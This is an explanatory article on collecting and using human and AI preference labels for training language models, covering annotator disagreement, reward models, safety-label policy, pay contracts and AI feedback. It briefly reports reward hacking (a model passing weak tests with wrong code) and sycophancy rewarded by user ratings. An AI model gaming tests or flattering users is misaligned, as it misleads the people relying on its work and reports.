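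These results don't show that one group's labels were better. GPT-4o-mini judged which answers were emotionally aware, and its standard may be closer to that of the liberal and white raters. Conservative and Black participants had rated the original answers as more emotionally aware, so their labels may have included fewer low ratings to train on.

The paper reports that men rated answers as 18% less toxic than women did, but the 18% is a difference in odds. If half of the women called an answer toxic, about 45% of comparable men would. Members of the same group also disagreed considerably, with Krippendorff's alpha between 0.33 and 0.44 for toxicity. Recruiting more members of a group can broaden the range of judgements, but no single member's judgement can represent the whole group.

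DPO also reduced toxicity less when it trained for toxicity and emotional awareness together (0.159) than for toxicity alone (0.243), and emotional awareness did not improve significantly more. GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, reduced toxicity by only 0.020 on the combined data. A developer who wants to represent several values therefore has to check whether training has weakened any of them.

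### Reward models that miss a split

If a reward model gave nearly equal rewards to answers that divide people, a developer could use the small gap as a warning. Zhang and colleagues tested this with reward models they trained on MultiPref and HelpSteer2, and with two large public ones. For each model, they calculated the probability that a pair on which annotators sharply disagreed had a smaller reward gap than a pair on which they agreed. The probabilities were between 0.40 and 0.49, where chance is 0.5, so the gaps were, if anything, slightly larger on the divided pairs. Training on every annotator's label instead of the majority label made little difference.

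A reward model may score two answers far apart even when people disagree about which is better, possibly because the answers differ in an obvious way, such as length. When a user asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, one answer was 356 words long and the other 53. If most annotators in the dataset like detail, the reward model may give the long answer a much higher score, even though many people asking about a necklace would prefer the short one.

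To detect such splits, Zhang and colleagues trained reward models that predict a mean and a variance for each answer instead of one number. Suppose two answers have the same mean reward. If the difference between their rewards has a standard deviation of 0.5, the researchers' formula predicts that 68% of annotators will call it a tie and almost nobody will have a strong preference. With a standard deviation of 2, only 20% will call it a tie, while 23% will strongly prefer one answer and 23% the other. An ordinary reward model would give the same output in both cases.

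These models picked the preferred answer about as often as standard ones did, and their scores for recognising divided pairs rose to 0.62 on MultiPref and 0.58 on HelpSteer2. Another version, which predicts how many annotators will give each rating from 1 to 5, reached 0.65 on HelpSteer2. Even this version puts a divided pair and an agreed pair in the wrong order about a third of the time. A developer could use it to select pairs for further annotation, but shouldn't rely on it to settle them.

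### When people accept more than one answer

Annotators can seem more divided than they are when they have to pick one winning answer. Chua and colleagues instead let 20 Malaysians mark each of three answers to a prompt as acceptable or not. Three people judged the answers to each of 107 prompts on topics such as religion, language and work. Raters accepted more than one answer 70% of the time. On 79% of the prompts, at least two answers had majority support, so choosing a single winner would discard an answer that most raters accepted.

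The 79% figure is weaker evidence of hidden agreement than it appears. Participants accepted 65% of all answers. If they had accepted each answer independently at random with that probability, about 80% of prompts would still have had two or more answers with majority support. The figure therefore shows that participants would accept several answers, but not that they agreed on which ones.

The raters' written explanations help more. For a prompt about showing solidarity with Gaza at work, all three raters accepted an answer with practical advice. Two also accepted an answer that weighed moral principle against career obligations, explaining that it offered realistic options. A forced choice between the two answers would not have recorded their reason for accepting both.

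Chua and colleagues did not train a model, and a reward model can give two acceptable answers almost the same score. Problems arise when annotators have to pick one, or when training turns a small difference in reward into a near certainty. Asking annotators whether each answer is acceptable avoids the forced choice, but training can still exaggerate small differences in reward.

### What should happen to a contested harm label?

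One MultiPref prompt is a request for concepts to include in a video game about overthrowing the US government. One answer is a refusal, and the other helps with the game. Three annotators might call the helpful answer safe while two call it harmful.

A developer who treats disagreement as noise would collect more labels, give less weight to unreliable annotators and train on the resulting verdict. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that this works when people understand a question the same way, have settled views and can express them on the form. Many comparisons with a clear difference in quality probably meet these conditions. More elaborate statistical models can also adjust for strict annotators and difficult items. But if the two objectors represent 40% of the public, extra labels will measure that minority more precisely and the verdict will still exclude it.

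A developer who sees the split as information about values would keep it and ask the objectors for their reasons. DICES, a 2023 dataset for evaluating the safety of conversational AI, takes this approach, according to Ali and colleagues. They also describe proposals for models that offer several reasonable answers, adopt a perspective on request or match the range of views in a population. Any of these could suit the video game, but they work less well when an answer might hurt someone else, because the user can't consent on that person's behalf.

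Ghafouri and colleagues would first check whether the five annotators hold stable views. Some annotators in PRISM, a dataset often cited as evidence that preferences differ between people, contradicted themselves, so a wide gap between two people's scores needn't mean that their values differ. The researchers recommend excluding arbitrary responses or giving them less weight, and improving the question when judgements depend on its wording. Stable preferences can then be used in training, with methods that represent more than one view where necessary.

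They acknowledge that full checks would be expensive and suggest repeating a small sample of items instead. Filtering annotators can also change a safety standard unintentionally. In PluriHarms, for example, keeping only the more consistent annotators would make the labels stricter.

Asking the five annotators again a few weeks later would help choose between these explanations. If the same two object for the same reasons, they probably have a real concern. If two different people object, the original split was more likely due to chance or indecision. If the objections disappear when the prompt says "stage a revolution" instead of "overthrow the government", the wording mattered more than the game. Different prompts in one dataset may well give different results, so a developer shouldn't apply one explanation to all of them.

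### When should a safety policy override the vote?

Even when annotators' preferences are stable, the majority shouldn't decide every case. In one PluriHarms prompt, someone asks for help pushing a nuclear reactor past its safety limits. A developer can refuse that request regardless of how a panel votes. An accident would be irreversible and would harm people who had no say in the decision, and most annotators can't judge how useful the technical details would be.

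Zhang and colleagues mention a stricter rule than majority voting, which is to refuse if anyone thinks complying is unsafe. Suppose each of five annotators independently recognises a serious danger 60% of the time. A majority will flag it 68% of the time, and at least one annotator will 99% of the time. But if each annotator also mistakes a harmless request for a dangerous one 5% of the time, at least one of the five will object to 23% of harmless requests. With 20 annotators, that rises to 64%.

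A single annotator's objection is a sensible reason to have an expert review a request that could lead to mass casualties, but a poor reason to refuse a question about a video game. If none of the annotators has the technical knowledge to recognise a danger, even a rule that acts on a single objection will miss it, so the policy also needs expertise from outside the panel.

A policy should also override a vote that would approve a false or demeaning claim about a group. Answer B about the neighbour with schizophrenia would be false and demeaning even if most annotators preferred it. Policies can also impose one group's values, as the PKU-SafeRLHF guidelines on political discussion do. A developer should therefore say which harm a rule prevents and what it still allows, so that people outside the company can challenge the rule.

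Some automatic evaluations penalise developers for caution. Zhang and colleagues used one of their own reward models to select the 50 most divisive prompts in WildBench, a test in which an AI judge scores answers to real users' requests. For 21 of these prompts, some answers complied and others refused, and the judge preferred compliance every time.

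## How can annotation be improved, and can AI do it?

Once a developer has decided whose judgements should count, she still has to collect them well. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, a project at the company Skywork AI, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) had the same annotators label three similar sets of preference pairs under different conditions, then trained a reward model with each set of labels. Before training on the new labels, the reward model averaged 71.0 on a collection of standard tests.

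| What the annotators had | Score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation and two answers | 71.4 | 0.4 |
| Notes on the pair and guidelines written for it | 72.1 | 1.1 |
| The notes, search engines, AI assistants and strict rules for checking | 74.2 | 3.2 |

A language model wrote the notes, which covered how objective and controversial the question was and what a user would want from an answer. Under the strict rules, annotators had to look up factual claims and have an AI assistant run any code. They could consult chatbots but had to make the final judgement themselves.

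The three sets were not perfectly matched. When the researchers trained reward models on them before the experiment, the scores differed by up to 0.6 points. The notes and guidelines added only 0.7 points, so their benefit is uncertain. The further 2.1 points from tools and checking rules are probably real, but we can't tell how much came from the search engines and how much from the chatbots' opinions.

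The evidence for training and expertise is less direct. *A Longitudinal Study on Different Annotator Feedback Loops in Complex RAG Tasks* (2025) cites earlier work in which self-assessment and expert feedback helped annotators improve. But in Yan and colleagues' comparison, trained experts and members of the public gave opposite verdicts on only 4.5% of pairs. Experts are probably worth paying for mainly when a layperson can't spot the mistake, as in a long program.

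Written reasons help a developer find what went wrong. Yeh and colleagues used them to separate plain mistakes from differences in taste. They did not compare labels given with and without reasons, so we don't know whether writing a reason improves the label.

Extra answer options are more clearly useful. The three annotators in that study found both answers bad in a quarter of the pairs, which a forced choice between them would have hidden. An "unsure" button would let an annotator pass a medical question to someone qualified instead of guessing. Some annotators would press it to save effort, so the developer should check whether anyone uses it far more often than others do on the same items.

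### Ratings or comparisons?

Developers usually collect comparisons because they assume that people compare answers more reliably than they rate them. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, tested this with 33 graduate students and 720 pairs of answers from Anthropic's preference data. In one task, the students rated each answer from 1 to 5. In the other, they chose the better answer or "none" and said how much better it was. Each student did both tasks on the same pairs at different times, and two students labelled each pair.

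| Agreement between two students | Ratings | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Kappa for the scores | 0.48 | 0.43 |
| Kappa for which answer won | 0.38 | 0.40 |
| Same verdict on the winner | 54% | 59% |
| Same verdict, or at least one student had no preference | 86% | 81% |

For the last three rows, the researchers treated the answer with the higher rating as the winner. They found no evidence that comparisons are of higher quality, but they defined quality as agreement and did not train a model on either set of labels.

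The choice of format still affected the labels. Individual students gave the same verdict in both formats on only 60% of the pairs, and most pairs that sharply divided students in one format did not do so in the other. Dsouza and Kovatchev conclude that the two tasks may measure different things. No student repeated a task in the same format, so some of the change could be ordinary inconsistency. The instructions also deliberately left "quality" undefined, so a student could have favoured safety at one time and helpfulness at another.

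Ratings do have one practical advantage over comparisons. A developer can see from ratings of 1 and 2 that both answers are bad, but not from a vote for the second. She could collect ratings on a sample of pairs and use comparisons for the rest.

### Paying for careful work

Paying annotators a flat rate per label gives them a reason to hurry, and the company can't directly observe how careful they are. In *How Humans Help LLMs*, Liu and colleagues propose repeating items as a check and compare two contracts that base pay on the results. Under a bonus contract, the annotator receives a fixed extra sum if enough of her repeated labels match. Under a linear contract, her pay rises with every match.

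A bonus motivates people mainly near the threshold. Suppose the company repeats 100 items and pays a bonus for at least 90 matches. An annotator who expects about 97 matches gains almost nothing from being more careful, and one who expects 70 is unlikely to get the bonus anyway. A linear contract pays both annotators the same amount for each extra match.

Liu and colleagues measure how much worse off the company is than if it could observe care directly. With n checked items, this shortfall shrinks in proportion to

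1/√(I × n × log n) for a bonus, and 1/(I × n) for linear pay

Going from 25 to 100 repeated items would therefore cut the shortfall to about 42% of its previous size under a bonus and to 25% under linear pay. These figures come from long-run rates, so they are only approximate for small numbers of items. Earlier theoretical work found bonuses to be best, but it assumed that workers choose between a few fixed levels of effort. The result changes when effort can vary continuously.

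The quantity I is the Fisher information, which measures how much one checked item reveals about an annotator's care:

I = c² / (1 − c²η²)

Here η is the share of pairs she judges carefully, and c is how strongly the result of the check depends on care. For repeated items, c is 1 − δ, where δ allows for careful people sometimes changing their answers. With η at 0.9 and δ at 0.1, I is 2.36. If the company instead compares her labels with an expert's, and 90% of both careful people and experts would choose the same answer, I is 0.61. If only 70% would, I is 0.026, and the company needs about 90 expert checks to learn as much as it would from one repeated item.

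No annotators took part in this analysis. The model assumes that annotators know the rule, weigh pay against effort and are equally careful on every pair. A company that pays for consistency should also include hidden items on which simple habits, such as always choosing the longer answer, give the wrong result.

### Filtering users' votes

Chatbot users sometimes see two answers and choose one, which gives the developer free labels from people who know what they wanted. But she can't ask them to label the same pair twice or slip test questions into their conversations. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, suggest taking the two answers from different models, one of them stronger. Someone who reads the answers should usually prefer the stronger model's, while someone who clicks at random will choose it half the time. In their formula,

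P(user picks the stronger model) = ½ + η(μ − ½)

where η is the user's attentiveness and μ is how often a fully attentive user would pick the stronger model. If μ is 0.98, an attentive user picks it in about 49 of 50 votes, and a user with η of 0.2 in about 30. If μ is 0.74, the numbers are 37 and 27, which are harder to tell apart. If the models are equally good, both users pick each model about 25 times and the method fails.

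Cai and Li simulated 400 users with 50 votes each and trained a Qwen model with DPO. Keeping the 80% of users who seemed most attentive raised its win rate against the starting model by 1 to 6 points in the four main tests. When both answers came from the same model, filtering left the win rate at 59%, but removing the users who were actually least attentive would have raised it to 67%.

Real users would be harder to sort. In the simulation, a reward model supplied every attentive judgement, so all attentive users had the same taste. A real person who reads carefully but prefers the weaker model's shorter answers would look careless. The filter also can't detect attentive users who reward flattery, a danger with the thumbs-up ratings behind the GPT-4o update. If the stronger model flatters more, those users would look especially attentive.

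### What should a fixed budget buy?

Suppose a developer has $30,000. A crowdworker charges $1 per label and an expert $5. On nine-tenths of the pairs, crowdworkers are right 80% of the time and make independent mistakes. The other tenth concerns a widespread myth, and crowdworkers are right on only 20% of those pairs. Experts are right 95% of the time on both kinds. New pairs cost nothing to produce.

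We can compare the options by how many error-free labels each is worth. On close calls, a label with error rate e is worth (1 − 2e)² of an error-free one, so labeling with 20% error requires 2.8 times as many labels as error-free labeling would.

| Purchase | Ordinary pairs, in error-free labels | Pairs about the myth |
|---|---|---|
| 30,000 pairs, one crowdworker each | 9,720 | Model learns the myth |
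| 10,000 pairs, majority of three crowdworkers | 5,650 | Model learns the myth |
| 6,000 pairs, one expert each | 4,370 | Worth 490, correct |
| 20,000 ordinary pairs to crowdworkers, 2,000 myth pairs to experts | 7,200 | Worth 1,620, correct |

For ordinary pairs, it is best to label as many as possible, once each. Repeating labels makes each one more accurate, but the reward model would learn more if the money were spent on new pairs. Some repetition is still worthwhile for measuring disagreement, and the best strategy would change if good prompts were expensive. For the myth, adding crowdworkers only increases confidence in the wrong answer.

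The mixed purchase works only if the developer knows which topics the crowd mislabels. She could pay an expert $100 per topic to relabel 20 pairs on each. Under these assumptions, the expert would disagree with the crowd on about five pairs from an ordinary topic and 15 pairs about the myth. Twenty pairs are therefore enough to detect an error this large, but not a subtle one.

### From human feedback to AI feedback

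AI labels cost far less than human labels, so a developer could spend most of the budget on experts and let a model label everything else. Anthropic's Constitutional AI project tried an early version of this in 2022. A model answered hostile prompts, criticised its own answers against a written principle and rewrote them, and the researchers fine-tuned it on the rewrites. The fine-tuned model then produced pairs of answers, and another model used a principle to choose the better answer in each pair. People wrote the principles and still supplied the labels for helpfulness.

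The AI's label was a probability instead of a vote. If it gave answer A 80%, the reward model's loss was

−0.8 log s − 0.2 log(1 − s)

where s is the reward model's own probability for A. When the AI reasoned step by step before choosing, its probabilities came out close to 0 or 1, and the researchers got better results by limiting them to between 40% and 60%. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, that limit keeps the reward gap a single label calls for to log(0.6/0.4), or 0.41, so no label could push the model very far.

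Anthropic's researchers called this kind of training reinforcement learning from AI feedback, or RLAIF. In 2023, researchers at Google compared it with RLHF on summaries and helpful dialogue, and human raters preferred the RLAIF and RLHF models about equally often. This suggested that AI labels could replace ordinary human labels on such tasks. But the raters could have had the same blind spots as the annotators, so the comparison did not show that either set of labels was free of shared errors.

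AI feedback makes it easier to change a labeling policy, because a developer can edit a principle and relabel the whole dataset instead of retraining hundreds of annotators. But if the AI misreads a rule, it can cause systematic errors in every pair to which the rule applies, whereas a single human annotator's misreading affects only her share of the labels.

### Using human labels to guide AI ones

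The Skywork researchers used a small number of carefully checked human labels to direct a much larger number of AI labels. They began with public preference pairs and worked in eight rounds. In each round, they tested the current reward model on the human-labelled pairs, then searched for similar unlabelled ones. They retrieved up to eight for each pair the model ranked wrongly. If the model gave the right answer a probability p above one half, they retrieved 8(1 − p), rounded up, which is four at p = 0.6 and one at p = 0.9.

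Several language models then labelled the retrieved pairs, using similar human-labelled pairs as examples. After about a million pairs, the researchers stopped using human annotators. They kept public pairs whose labels matched the reward model's ranking and sent most of the others to the language models. This produced 26 million pairs from an initial 40 million.

They tested each part separately in the first round to find out which ones mattered. Filtering by AI judges alone improved the reward model by 0.1 points, which could be chance. Human labelling added 2.3 points, and showing the AI judges similar human-labelled examples added 0.9. More data did not make up for poor labels. In an early version of the project, adding 12 million unfiltered pairs did not improve on the initial reward model, whereas training on 290,000 curated pairs was enough to beat the best earlier open model, which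 was almost nine times as large.

The table compares the final reward model with older Skywork models of the same size.

| Test | Older model | Skywork-Reward-V2 |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising factual errors | 69.9 | 84.6 |
| Checking precise instructions | 42.5 | 66.2 |
| Safety | 93.3 | 96.7 |
| Hard cases, where style favours the worse answer | 49.3 | 86.5 |

The last row is the most striking, because a preference for style is a systematic error that more of the same labels would not remove. But the new model also had several hundred times as much data, so it's unclear how much of the improvement came from quality and how much from quantity. These tests all measure reward models, and a better score doesn't guarantee a better chatbot. Liu, Zeng and colleagues themselves show that gains on RewardBench often fail to carry over to other tests.

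Skywork raised its average score from 85.8 to 88.6 by swapping the labels on discarded pairs and adding them back. In PrefCleanBench, swapping labels automatically usually made results worse. The human examples that guided Skywork's judges may explain the difference, but the two projects also used different data and measured different things.

The 0.1-point result for AI judges alone may already be out of date. The researchers suggest that weak judges could be the cause, and judges have improved. On JudgeBench, a test of difficult comparisons, they report that GPT-4o scored 59.8% and o3-mini, a later model that reasons before it answers, scored 86.2%. The improvement was largest in reasoning and coding. On knowledge questions, o3-mini scored only 67.5%.

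### When AI annotators agree with one another

Developers sometimes cite agreement between models as evidence that AI labels are reliable. Jin, Shen and colleagues (2025) do this in *TaP* for a Chinese preference dataset in which AI wrote all the prompts, answers and labels. They had three doctoral students and six language models judge the same 300 pairs.

| Annotators compared | Lowest agreement | Average | Highest agreement |
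|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 76.7% | 78.5% | 80.0% |
| A person and a model | 74.3% | 82.9% | 90.3% |
| Two models | 89.6% | 92.7% | 96.0% |

Jin and colleagues conclude that the models reliably reflect human preferences. Another explanation for the last row is that the models make the same mistakes, and a rough calculation supports it. If we ignore ties and assume that every pair has one right answer and that people's mistakes are independent of each other and of the models', then two people who agree 78.5% of the time are each right about 88% of the time. A model that agrees with such people 82.9% of the time must be right about 94% of the time. Two models with that accuracy and independent mistakes would agree on 88% of pairs, but the actual figure was almost 93%.

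On these assumptions, the extra five points come from shared errors. They could also come from chance, since there were only 300 pairs, or from a preference that the models share and people don't. The same calculation makes the models more accurate than the students, so it doesn't justify going back to human labels everywhere. It does mean that a fifth or sixth model adds less to a panel than a voter with independent errors would.

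Dsouza and Kovatchev found a similar pattern in models with up to 8 billion parameters. They inferred each model's preference from the probabilities it assigned to the two answers. For most pairs of models, the labels agreed with a weighted kappa above 0.8, but they matched people's labels only moderately. After instruction training, a model's labels also matched its labels from before that training more closely than they matched people's. Probability is an indirect measure of preference, since an answer can be probable without being good, so the result is weak evidence about a strong model that reads a policy and gives a reasoned verdict.

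Fine-tuning on about 20,000 of TaP's examples usually gave better results than fine-tuning on BELLE, a dataset of 3.6 million, though not for Gemma-2-9B on one of the two tests when DeepSeek-V3 was the judge. With DPO, TaP's AI labels also generally gave higher scores than Huozi-RLHF, a human-labelled dataset. But TaP had 15 times as many pairs, with different prompts and longer answers, and AI judges did the grading, so the comparison doesn't show that a model labelled any given pair better than a person would.

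### Dividing the work

A program can replace the annotator when a problem has a definite solution. For example, it can compare a sum with the correct total or run code against tests. People still have to write good tests, since a model can learn to pass weak ones with wrong code.

Developers still spend heavily on human-made data. Surge AI, which has sold it to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, had revenue of $1.2 billion in 2024 and now emphasises specialised fields such as medicine and law. This emphasis fits the cost example, in which experts are worth five times the price only where ordinary annotators fail. But a supplier's revenue doesn't measure how much its labels improve a model.

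Researchers have begun to automate the decision about which pairs people should label. HyPER, a method from 2025, predicts how well a reward model would perform with different mixtures of human and AI labels and picks the best mixture. According to *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026), HyPER's developers tested it on reward models and on choosing the best of several answers, but did not establish whether the benefit extends to DPO or reinforcement learning. The 2026 paper proposes considering how well the labels represent different groups of users when allocating human labelling, and letting AI label the remaining pairs. Representation matters because an AI labeller may predict some groups' preferences much better than others', and a developer who looks only at average accuracy could miss that.

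Having a person check an AI's labels does not reliably catch its errors. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), annotators corrected tables of emissions data that an AI had already labelled. Those with a favourable view of AI left more of its errors uncorrected. Those with a negative view sometimes changed correct labels, but they were more accurate overall. The AI's accuracy on the first three tables did not affect how people treated the next seven. More than half of the annotators had skipped the survey on attitudes, and the attitudes may not have caused the difference. Still, a developer could reasonably ask people for their own judgement before showing them the AI's.

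People's approval of AI labels is also a poor test of their accuracy. In *Identifying, Explaining, and Correcting Ableist Language with AI* (2026), participants agreed about equally often with AI and human annotations of language that demeans disabled people, 72.3% of the time on average. More of them preferred the AI annotator, partly for its clarity and formatting. The paper presents this as evidence of comparable accuracy, but clear formatting can also make a wrong explanation convincing.

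### Judgements that still need people

The case for human labels is strongest for questions about what people want or will accept, because their answers are what the developer is trying to measure. A model can predict that a Malaysian user will accept a certain reply about work and religion, but only Malaysians can confirm it. Models are also unreliable at predicting where people will disagree. In Dsouza and Kovatchev's study, the pairs on which models disagreed overlapped by less than 7% with the pairs on which students disagreed. Larger models may do better, but a developer can find out only by asking people.

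There is also direct evidence that AI can struggle with annotation that requires local and cultural knowledge. The automatic judge in the Pluralis project missed about two-thirds of the violations that local annotators found in the best-behaved models, even after researchers used human labels to improve it. Models also rated speakers of African American English more harshly when the prompt named the dialect.

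For factual and technical questions, the need for human annotators depends on whether they know more than the model or can check what it can't. A crowdworker with three minutes and no sources adds little to a strong AI judge. A doctor who recognises a dangerous dose adds more, as does anyone who can test an answer in practice, for example by following a recipe or a repair guide.

People also need to check the AI labellers, and to check each topic separately. If experts examine 300 randomly chosen AI labels and find no errors, the true error rate could still be about 1%, which would be 10,000 wrong labels in a million. Those errors would hardly matter if they were scattered across the dataset, but if they were all about schizophrenia and violence, they could teach the model to prefer answer B.
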